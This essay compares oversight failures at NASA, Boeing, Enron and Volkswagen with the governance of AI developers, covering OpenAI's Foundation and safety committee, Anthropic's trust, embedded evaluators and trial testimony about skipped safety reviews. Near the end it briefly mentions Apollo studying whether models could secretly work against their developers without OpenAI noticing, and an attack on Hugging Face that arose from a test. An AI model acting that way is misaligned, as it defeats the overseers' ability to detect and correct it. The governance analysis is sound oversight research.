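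Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, had suggested warning Aldrich that Thiokol might recommend a delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. At about 11.30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich, but only to discuss other matters, mainly the rough seas facing the ships due to collect the used boosters. Mulloy testified that he didn't mention the O-rings because they were a Level III issue that Level III had resolved. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of the launch site all later said they hadn't known about Thiokol's objections.

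Aldrich and Moore also didn't know that NASA had formally restricted launches in July 1985 because of O-ring damage, or that Mulloy had waived the restriction for six flights in a row. NASA had a system for tracking anomalies from flight to flight, but the booster project didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it was never entered and they would not have learned of it there.

The managers who didn't tell Aldrich about the O-rings did call him about the ships that same night, through the same hierarchy, because a written launch criterion required them to discuss the weather at sea. No criterion covered the temperature of the O-rings, so he heard about a risk of losing some parachutes but not about a risk of losing the shuttle. A rule about which disagreements must go to the next level might have helped more than a different organisation chart.

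Inquiries disagree about how much communication mattered. The Presidential Commission criticised Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems to itself and concluded that Thiokol had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer". Vaughan's reanalysis, published ten years after the accident, portrays managers who followed the rules as they understood them. Mulloy's testimony supports her, since he believed the launch broke no criterion and needed no waiver. Lovingood's suggestion fits her account less well, because it shows that a colleague thought more senior managers should handle the matter. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the commission's work, blamed years of poor technical decisions more than poor communication.

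It is also uncertain whether better information would have stopped the launch. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected if he had known how many Thiokol engineers opposed it. But he admitted hearing on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended against launching below 53°F. He then saw the company's signed recommendation to launch. He told nobody above him about the concerns because he was outside the reporting chain.

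All of this could have happened without anyone hiding evidence before the launch. According to the Online Ethics Center, the commission later learned of the teleconference from Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had argued for a delay.

Seventeen years later, NASA lost Columbia after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that foam had come loose on earlier flights without disaster and that managers had come to accept it. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused. Once again, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

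### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed 189 people. A similar failure killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March.

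The FAA delegated much of the certification work to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who checked Boeing's designs on the agency's behalf. This is practical because the people who know an aircraft best usually work for its manufacturer, but it also means that a representative has to decide what to tell the regulator about their own employer's decisions. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a representative who raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, both of which contributed to the crashes. He didn't relay his concerns to the FAA, and Boeing didn't adequately change the design.

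Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA examined MCAS. In 2013 a representative agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system that adjusts the tail, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training. In an earlier simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test, though the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges that no rule required it to.

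Some of the information Boeing gave the FAA did not spread within the agency. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew Boeing had extended MCAS to work at lower speeds, but key certification engineers said they did not know. The House committee also found cases, involving Boeing aircraft more generally, in which FAA specialists had the facts but their managers overruled them and sided with the company.

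Whether Boeing deliberately deceived the FAA is disputed. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, describe a "culture of concealment" and note, for example, that Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning that an alert for disagreeing sensors didn't work on most of them. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, in 2022. Even if the certification did comply, the aircraft was unsafe, and the committee treats compliance as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

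### Enron's deals with itself

*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) examined partnerships that Enron employees managed while also working for the company. Many of the partnerships' deals used special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for a narrow financial task. Accounting rules let Enron leave such an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity and had contributed at least 3% of its assets, with that money at risk.

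In 1997 Enron needed a new partner for an investment fund whose debts it wanted to keep off its books. Chewco, an entity managed by Enron finance employee Michael Kopper, bought the old partner's share. Kopper and Enron couldn't find an outside investor, so they financed the purchase almost entirely with debt. Chewco therefore lacked the 3% outside equity it needed to stay off Enron's books, but Enron left it out of its accounts until November 2001. Correcting the accounts for Chewco and a second partnership cut Enron's reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $508 million, or about 19%.

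Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, ran two other partnerships, which helped Enron create entities that promised to cover losses on its investments. In a simplified example, Enron gives an entity $80 million of Enron stock in return for a promise to cover any fall in an investment's value. The investment loses $50 million. Enron records both the loss and a $50 million gain from the promise, so its profit doesn't change, even though Enron itself provided the money to cover the loss. If Enron's share price has also halved, the entity's stock is worth only $40 million, and it can't cover the full loss.

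In the second half of 2000, a group of these entities provided $532 million of Enron's $650 million in pre-tax earnings. By then, two of them had begun to run short of money to pay Enron.

Enron's board approved Fastow's role knowing that it created a conflict of interest. The board relied on the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer to review every deal, but Powers and colleagues found that both men understood this task more narrowly than the board did. The board's audit committee also reviewed the deals each year, but its members discussed them for only 10 to 15 minutes a meeting, according to HeraldNet's *Taking stock of Enron’s board*. A team of 19 lawyers and 13 accountants spent three months investigating the same deals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Schemes Reflect Culture, Report’s Author Says*.

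Arthur Andersen, Enron's outside auditor, earned $5.7 million for advice on these partnerships, on top of its normal audit fees. It then audited accounts that depended on that advice. Directors heard that Andersen was "comfortable" with one of the largest schemes, which seems to have reassured them about a deal that many didn't understand.

Managers withheld some facts from the board. In March 2001, for instance, they propped up the failing entities with more than $800 million of contracts for Enron stock, apparently without telling the directors. But the directors also didn't ask some questions they easily could have. Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships, and nobody asked him what he had earned until October 2001, after press reports about him.

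The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) lists high-risk accounting and inappropriate conflicts of interest among its findings about the board. The subcommittee issued more than 50 subpoenas. The committee that Enron's board appointed to investigate, led by William Powers, could not compel evidence, and Andrew Fastow, the former chief financial officer, refused to answer most of its questions. Herbert Winokur, one of its three members, had chaired the board's finance committee during the period under investigation, so the other two wrote the parts that judged the board.

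Falling share prices exposed the losses. Enron closed the entities in September 2001, announced a $544 million charge in October and filed for bankruptcy in December. Its treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, said he had taken serious concerns about the partnerships to Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, in March 2000. They disagree about parts of that conversation, and McMahon did not go to the board.

### A test that the car could recognise

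Volkswagen deceived regulators more by exploiting their emissions test than by using separate companies. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to US criminal charges and accepted a statement of facts. According to that statement, supervisors in engine development concluded around 2006 that they couldn't build a diesel car that would both meet new US pollution limits and sell well. They had engineers develop software that recognised the official test, ran the full pollution controls during it, and weakened them on the road.

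Some of the engineers objected. After hearing about the software in November 2006, a senior manager told staff to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

A US subsidiary applied for approval to sell the cars. American regulators tested them in a laboratory, on rollers, with a standard driving pattern. The results were accurate for the laboratory but were a poor guide to emissions on the road, where some cars emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Additional reviewers could have read the laboratory results without finding anything wrong.

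Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. After they published their results in 2014, Volkswagen employees gave regulators misleading technical explanations for more than a year. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told California officials that the cars behaved differently in tests.

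The statement of facts is reliable evidence that Volkswagen cheated, because the company admitted it. It is weaker evidence about how far up the company the knowledge went, because prosecutors and Volkswagen negotiated the text and it doesn't name the supervisors.

### Which boundary mattered

| Case | Who decided | Who carried it out | What reviewers saw | Where information stopped | What exposed it |
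|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Managers at Thiokol and NASA | Launch staff | A signed recommendation to launch | Between two levels of NASA | The accident, then a contractor's manager |
| 737 MAX | Boeing managers, with FAA approval | Boeing engineers | A description that played down MCAS | Between Boeing and the FAA, and inside the FAA | Two crashes |
| Enron | Senior managers and the board | Finance staff and partnerships | Short presentations and other reviewers' approval | Between the finance department and the board | Falling share prices |
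| Volkswagen | Engine-development managers | Software engineers | Genuine results from an unrepresentative test | Between the company and regulators | Road tests by outside researchers |

Information sometimes crossed from one organization to another before it stopped. Thiokol's engineers plainly told NASA, their customer, that they opposed the Challenger launch, but the warning stopped inside NASA. The commercial relationship did harm by giving Thiokol a reason to change its advice. Enron's scheme, by contrast, needed separate entities, because the company couldn't have recorded a gain from a promise it had openly made to itself.

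The cases also call for different remedies. Moore might have learned about the O-rings by asking the right person. Fastow and Volkswagen's supervisors would probably have given false answers, so overseers needed evidence that those people didn't control, such as bank records or emissions tests on public roads. Independent evidence would also have helped the FAA, whether or not Boeing meant to mislead it.

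### Four failures and no successes

The official reviewers did not find the problem in time in any of these cases. This is partly because governments choose which cases to investigate by their outcome. If a reviewer at Level II had heard about the O-rings and postponed the launch, there would have been no presidential commission. When similar structures succeed, usually no one writes a report.

Several inquiries can find the same structural feature even if that feature has no effect on safety. Suppose that 95% of large organisations pass safety information across a boundary between departments, companies or levels of management, and that these boundaries make no difference to safety. Four randomly chosen failures would all involve such a boundary about 81% of the time (0.95^4). To learn whether boundaries matter, a researcher would also have to examine organisations that didn't fail. For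 decades, for example, the FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees to help certify aircraft, and most of those aircraft have flown safely.

Past success can mislead in the same way. Mulloy objected to a new temperature limit partly because NASA had flown 24 times under the existing criteria. If every launch had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row (0.96^24).

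Investigators also know the outcome, so they can more easily pick out the one memo that mattered than a manager at the time, who also received many warnings that came to nothing. Many later accounts of the Challenger disaster use the commission's evidence, so their agreement with the commission is weaker support for its conclusions than it seems.

Inquiries are still good evidence that something can happen. At Enron, the board, a large auditing firm and experienced lawyers all approved parts of the fraud. Comparing decisions within a single case also avoids some of the selection problem. Marshall's managers, for example, handled two risks very differently on the same night.

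### Enron as a warning to AI companies

In *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron*, Winecoff (2024) argues that AI companies, like Enron, pursue innovation much faster than they build ways to manage risk. She recommends that they turn their stated values into working procedures, protect and reward staff who raise problems, give risk teams real authority, and avoid hiring only people who think alike.

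Her comparison is most convincing on outside auditors. Andersen earned large fees from Enron and became too close to it to judge it objectively. AI companies could likewise choose lenient evaluators, particularly since, as Winecoff notes, the field has no common professional standards for audits. But Andersen had such standards and still failed, so an AI evaluator would also need access to systems the developer hadn't specially prepared and income that didn't depend on pleasing the developer.

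The argument about culture is harder to assess. Powers and colleagues mention a culture that "appears to have encouraged pushing the limits". But many companies are competitive, take risks and hire like-minded people without committing fraud, and Enron's collapse alone can't show how much those traits raise the likelihood of fraud. People may also see a resemblance to Enron in any ambitious company they already distrust.

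Winecoff doesn't discuss Enron's separate entities, the part of the case most relevant to corporate structure. Enron's accounts relied on protection from entities that couldn't provide it. The fictional developer Tarnbrook did something similar by mistake when it listed a filter as a safeguard without checking whether its cloud partner had switched it on. In either case, an overseer should ask whether the other entity can do what the company assumes in its report, and whether it has agreed to.

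Enron's losses had to come out eventually because its entities ran out of money to cover them. AI developers are harder to oversee because an unsafe decision about a model may cause no visible harm for years, or ever, so nothing comparable forces them to disclose it. Winecoff wrote in March 2024 that AI companies might also escape legal consequences for harm because regulation was uneven. That legal difference from Enron has since narrowed, as California has passed SB 53 and sued OpenAI.

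## Legal structures and review bodies of AI developers

Some AI developers have unusual legal structures, mostly because their founders wanted someone other than investors to be able to overrule the company. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and a trust elects some of Anthropic's directors. How much these structures help oversight depends on who can see a decision to train or release a model, who can stop it, and who appoints those people.

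### Why a nonprofit still controls OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In 2024 it planned to simplify this arrangement. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and it did.

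Jennings and Bonta had a say because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

OpenAI announced a new structure on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's *Our structure* put the Foundation's stake at 26%, Microsoft's at roughly 27%, and the combined stake of other investors and current and former employees at 47%.

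The Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI Group would not normally be enough to control the company. Its control comes from special "Class N" shares, which give it the sole power to appoint directors. Microsoft owns slightly more of the company but can't appoint any directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, though neither attorney general's text describes that power as "sole", so other shareholders may be able to remove them too. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

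Its control lasts only as long as it keeps the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

### The attorneys general's conditions

The California Attorney General (2025) recorded OpenAI's promises in a memorandum of understanding, and Delaware obtained largely the same ones. Under one of them, when OpenAI Group's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. An ordinary public benefit corporation only has to balance the two.

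This condition is hard to enforce. A director who wanted an early release for commercial reasons could defend it as serving the mission, by arguing that a delay would let a less careful competitor get ahead, and the minutes would record that argument.

Another condition concerns the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors that was much less independent at first. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, its leaders included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. That September, Fortune (2024) reported that Altman was no longer a member and that Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would lead the committee. The committee also gained the power to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the safety concerns.

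The memorandum keeps this committee in the Foundation rather than the company. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI Group also had to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

An approval right helps a committee detect problems more than a power to halt does, because managers have to bring a decision to the committee before they act. If members could only halt things, they would first have to find out that there was something to halt. The contract isn't public, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks whether OpenAI keeps these promises, points out that the company hasn't said publicly what it counts as a safety and security matter.

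The uncertainty matters most for decisions that come before a release. The memorandum covers oversight of model development in general, but it expressly lets the committee halt only releases. It doesn't mention stopping a training run, a test or internal deployment. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came out of a test, so even a committee with a firm veto over every release might have had no authority over that test.

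The memorandum also limits the committee's oversight to OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates". Microsoft, which OpenAI doesn't control, sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. If the committee wanted a safeguard to apply there, OpenAI would have to put it in a contract, the step at which Tarnbrook's filter was lost.

### Who sees and stops what at OpenAI

| Body | What it can see | What it can stop | Who chooses its members |
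|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (staff) | Test results and the case for the safeguards | Nothing by itself; it advises the chief executive | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI Group's board | What managers report | Any company decision | The Foundation's board |
| Safety and Security Committee | What OpenAI Group's board sees, and whatever it asks for and gets | Releases, and other actions if the unpublished contract covers them | The Foundation's board |
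| The Foundation's board | Its committee's findings, and company resources it reasonably needs | Changes to the mission or a sale of the company; it can also replace the company's directors | Its existing directors |
| California's attorney general | Regular briefings and notice of major corporate changes | Nothing directly, but he can go to court | Voters |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the body closest to the evidence. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety framework, the group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Not For Private Gain notes that the newer Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with California and European rules, does not assign the group this role. That framework also mostly covers models OpenAI deploys externally, while the Preparedness Framework covers internal use as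 well. The group's role in internal decisions therefore rests mainly on a document that OpenAI can change at will.

As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, though it had said in August that it would. The framework did not mention that the Safety and Security Committee could overrule its thresholds, or that OpenAI now consisted of two entities. An engineer who consulted it would not have learned that the committee could stop a release.

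OpenAI also has a Mission Advisory Council, about which much less is public. After OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff in autumn 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed a letter to the council and the two safety bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, writing that all three bodies hold "oversight responsibility for safety". They didn't describe the council's powers, and neither the memorandum nor OpenAI's account of its structure mentions the council. It would be unwise to count it as a check on the company until OpenAI explains what the council can see and whether anyone has to listen to it.

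### Nine people on both boards

The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* counts two of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors as outside the board of the company, OpenAI Group. OpenAI's own announcements support this count. *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, all of whom except Kolter also serve on the company's board. In July 2026 the Foundation announced that two financial executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, were joining both boards. In September it added Paul Christiano to its own board only, bringing its total to 11. Kolter and Christiano attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

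The attorneys general had required a second director of this kind within a year. Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's version, which asks for at least two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board. California's version says that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter will serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means as of October 2025, an existing director should have left the company's board, and appointing a newcomer would not be enough. *Our structure* fits this reading, since it describes a second director who would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. But "current" could just as well mean current at the deadline, and even *OpenAI Report Card*, which is very critical of the company, accepts that OpenAI met the requirement.

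OpenAI says it chose the overlap "to avoid fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit, because the overlap removes one point at which a warning could get lost. A Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders would know only what the company told it, whereas nine of the Foundation's directors have already attended the company's discussions.

The Foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, but nine of the 11 people who would vote on that also sit on the company's board. The other two can't carry a vote alone because a majority takes six. The overlap therefore probably makes the Foundation better informed but less willing to act on what it knows.

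The same problem affects the Safety and Security Committee. Its other members in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and *Our structure* later listed all three as directors on both boards. If they are all still members, the committee now has five members including Christiano, and three of them also sit on the board of the company whose releases they review. CalMatters (2025) asked OpenAI for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence and got no reply.

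Some directors may also have financial ties to the company's success. *OpenAI Report Card* claims that D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. *Not For Private Gain* adds that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. These ties do not show that anyone has voted badly on a safety question. OpenAI describes D'Angelo as an independent director, but under the memorandum, OpenAI Group's board decides which of its own members count as independent. Directors who sit on both boards must also take annual training on their separate duties, and one of the trainers is the company's chief compliance officer.

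Christiano is a less comfortable choice for OpenAI. He led its research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he takes no part in OpenAI matters or model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He posted the same statement on the forum LessWrong as *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, with a rough estimate of the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In the comments there, he said he owned no OpenAI shares. He seems unlikely to approve decisions out of habit, but he is one member of a small committee.

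### What OpenAI's overseers can find out

As chair of the Safety and Security Committee, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety and security. This should make him only as well informed as the directors, and managers could still withhold facts from all of them, as managers did at Enron.

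The Foundation's right to resources from OpenAI Group could matter more. OpenAI Group must give it, free of charge, the staff, models and research it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could presumably use this right to borrow engineers who answer to it and have them test a model before a vote, instead of relying on someone else's report.

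As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no OpenAI Foundation staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company is the part that "ensures safety", while the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have meant that the Foundation has no oversight role. Still, a committee of part-time directors without staff will depend heavily on what the company's managers choose to show it.

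The committee does use its power, though. Kolter testified at the same trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. He said there had been no pushback. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's outside controller changes what the company does. It would be more useful to know how the committee learned of the problems behind those two delays. Internal reporting worked if the Safety Advisory Group brought them to the committee, but it may not have if Kolter noticed them in the data himself.

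Senior company staff must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The attorney general also gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of the state, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine such a change. The memorandum doesn't expressly require anyone to tell him when the committee delays a model or a test goes wrong. If he relied on the memorandum alone, he might not learn of either until a quarterly meeting up to three months later.

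OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or earlier, which could change these arrangements again. The campaign Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Class N shares and the committee's contract will remain in place. The campaign's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original plan, though the group thought it went against OpenAI's charitable mission.

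### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit above it. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Christiano was one of the first trustees. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, and it was due to elect a majority within four years. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

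Anthropic's trust can't halt a training run or a release, but it can elect directors who might, and replace them if they don't. The trustees don't sit on the board they help choose, which avoids the overlap at OpenAI and gives them less personal reason to excuse a problem. But they also miss the board's discussions, so they may not know that a director has ignored a warning, and they would probably learn of a problem later than OpenAI's Foundation would.

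A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This is a sensible precaution against trustees who behave badly, but it also lets investors weaken a body meant to be independent of them.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, deals with individual decisions. Under the May 2025 edition, which the company has since rewritten, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions, took reports from staff who suspected a breach of the policy, and had to tell the board promptly about any breach that created a serious risk of catastrophe. Because the officer approved training, this authority started before release, unlike the one power to halt that OpenAI's memorandum specifies.

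The officer also checked that major contracts were consistent with the policy. Someone with that duty at Tarnbrook might well have asked what Ostrey understood by "reasonable safety measures".

In 2024 Anthropic gave this job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He could understand the evidence without relying on a summary. But the appointment went against the separation of duties, because it made one person responsible both for research and for deciding whether its results were too dangerous.

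### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At the other large American developers, the people who review models mostly answer to the people who want to release them. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, a very large public company. The February 2025 edition of its safety framework sent plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities to internal councils that Google staffs itself, such as an AGI Safety Council. Alphabet's board sits above these councils, but a new model is one of many matters it considers. Alphabet's two founders have long held about half of the shareholder votes.

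Mark Zuckerberg has held more than half of the shareholder votes at Meta. The company's Oversight Board, an outside body, rules on posts and accounts rather than on whether an AI model is safe to release. Meta's 2025 safety framework left release decisions to the company's leaders.

According to *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (Arroyo, 2026), Elon Musk founded xAI and then merged it with his rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX also bought Cursor, which makes coding software, for $60 billion in August 2026. A merger like this can put more managers between an engineer and the board, but it doesn't create an overseer with separate duties, such as OpenAI's Foundation, since Musk leads the combined business.

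These companies' simpler structures do not clearly make them less safe. A Google engineer with a concern has fewer legal entities to understand, and a founder with a majority of the votes can stop a release quickly. But if the founder wants the release to go ahead, no outside trustee or foundation can replace the board.

### Evaluators inside the company

Contracted evaluators can see some things that these boards and committees don't. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work with the company's internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may see saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest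 reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, while OpenAI can still change the run.

OpenAI chose these organisations, which can report on a decision but can't stop it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi approves of the choice but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic and give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI calls the arrangement a first phase and says longer engagements will follow.

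Under the terms thezvi quotes, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

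The rule about employees is the more worrying restriction. An engineer's remark is often the first sign that a log is incomplete or that a test used the wrong copy of a model, and Apollo may not have time in four months to prove the problem independently. Being able to report a refusal helps, because a regulator would at least know there was something to ask about.

The Safety and Security Committee seems to lack people with the time and skill to investigate for themselves, and the evaluators could also fill that role. Apollo's published terms cover what it may tell the public but don't mention the committee. If Apollo could report an unconfirmed remark directly to Kolter, he could demand the evidence from the company, and no confidential information would have to leave OpenAI.

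## Staff testimony about safety reviews inside AI developers

OpenAI's published rules describe who should review a release. People who have worked there can say whether the reviews happened, and several have done so under oath. Others have made public statements, released documents or talked to reporters anonymously. Sworn testimony usually deserves the most weight, because witnesses risk prosecution for lying and face questions from opposing lawyers. Emails and memos from the time are also valuable, because their writers didn't yet know the outcome.

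### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Most of the sworn testimony comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he filed in 2024 and which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reports that Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of unjustly enriching themselves by straying from OpenAI's nonprofit mission. OpenAI and Microsoft, a co-defendant, replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm and now wanted to bring down a competitor of his own company, xAI.

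In May, a jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The case centered on whether OpenAI had wrongly turned itself into a profit-seeking company, and safety reviews came up mostly as evidence about its mission and Altman's honesty. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether any particular model skipped its review. The judge wouldn't let Musk's lawyer tell the jury that AI could kill everyone, because the trial wasn't about whether AI had damaged humanity.

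### Three releases

Witnesses described three releases in which a reviewer was, or may have been, left out.

| Release | Who decided | Who carried it out | Reviewer left out | How it came out in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft; who at OpenAI knew is unclear | Microsoft, through Bing | OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board | Testimony of a former safety employee |
| A later model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo | Altman, who allegedly said it needed no review | OpenAI staff | The Deployment Safety Board, if the review didn't happen | Testimony of the former technology chief |
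| ChatGPT | OpenAI's management | OpenAI staff | The nonprofit's board | Testimony of a former director |

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The board was an internal group that reviewed models before release. Campbell thought the model itself posed no huge risk, but she objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

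If Campbell is right about the risk, the release broke OpenAI's process without being unsafe. It is still a useful example because it is the only one of the three that involved a second company. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman* explains that Microsoft had the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, including Bing. A partner that already has a model doesn't need the developer's staff to release it, so the developer's review binds the partner only if their agreement requires it. Tarnbrook, the fictional developer, had the same problem with its cloud partner. Campbell's testimony doesn't establish whether Microsoft knew about the review, ignored it or thought it didn't apply.

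Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Sam Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). The New Yorker has identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

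According to Murati, Altman misinformed her about the review process rather than about the model. This kind of error can be hard for a review board to catch, because staff who believe a model is exempt don't submit it. The board would need its own list of upcoming releases to notice that one was missing.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a stronger claim, that Altman had released the model without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, who said a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, was assuming Molo's claim was true and giving an opinion about what a board should tolerate. Neither his answer nor Murati's testimony that Altman misdescribed the requirement shows that the review didn't happen.

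Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Altman rejected testimony portraying him as dishonest. His denial is general and doesn't explain what he told Murati about the lawyers.

The third episode is the launch of ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about releasing it "without any semblance of board communication", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Directors who learn of a launch when the public does can criticise it, but they can't ask for another test first. OpenAI's safety committee now has an approval right under an unpublished contract, which might prevent a repeat.

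All three witnesses had connections that could affect their evidence. Zilis works for Neuralink, another of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. Murati runs her own AI startup. Campbell left OpenAI after it dissolved her team. But two of them said things that helped OpenAI. Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023. Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers had called, played down the risk of the India release and agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This makes their criticism more credible, since a witness who only wanted to hurt OpenAI would probably not have said these things.

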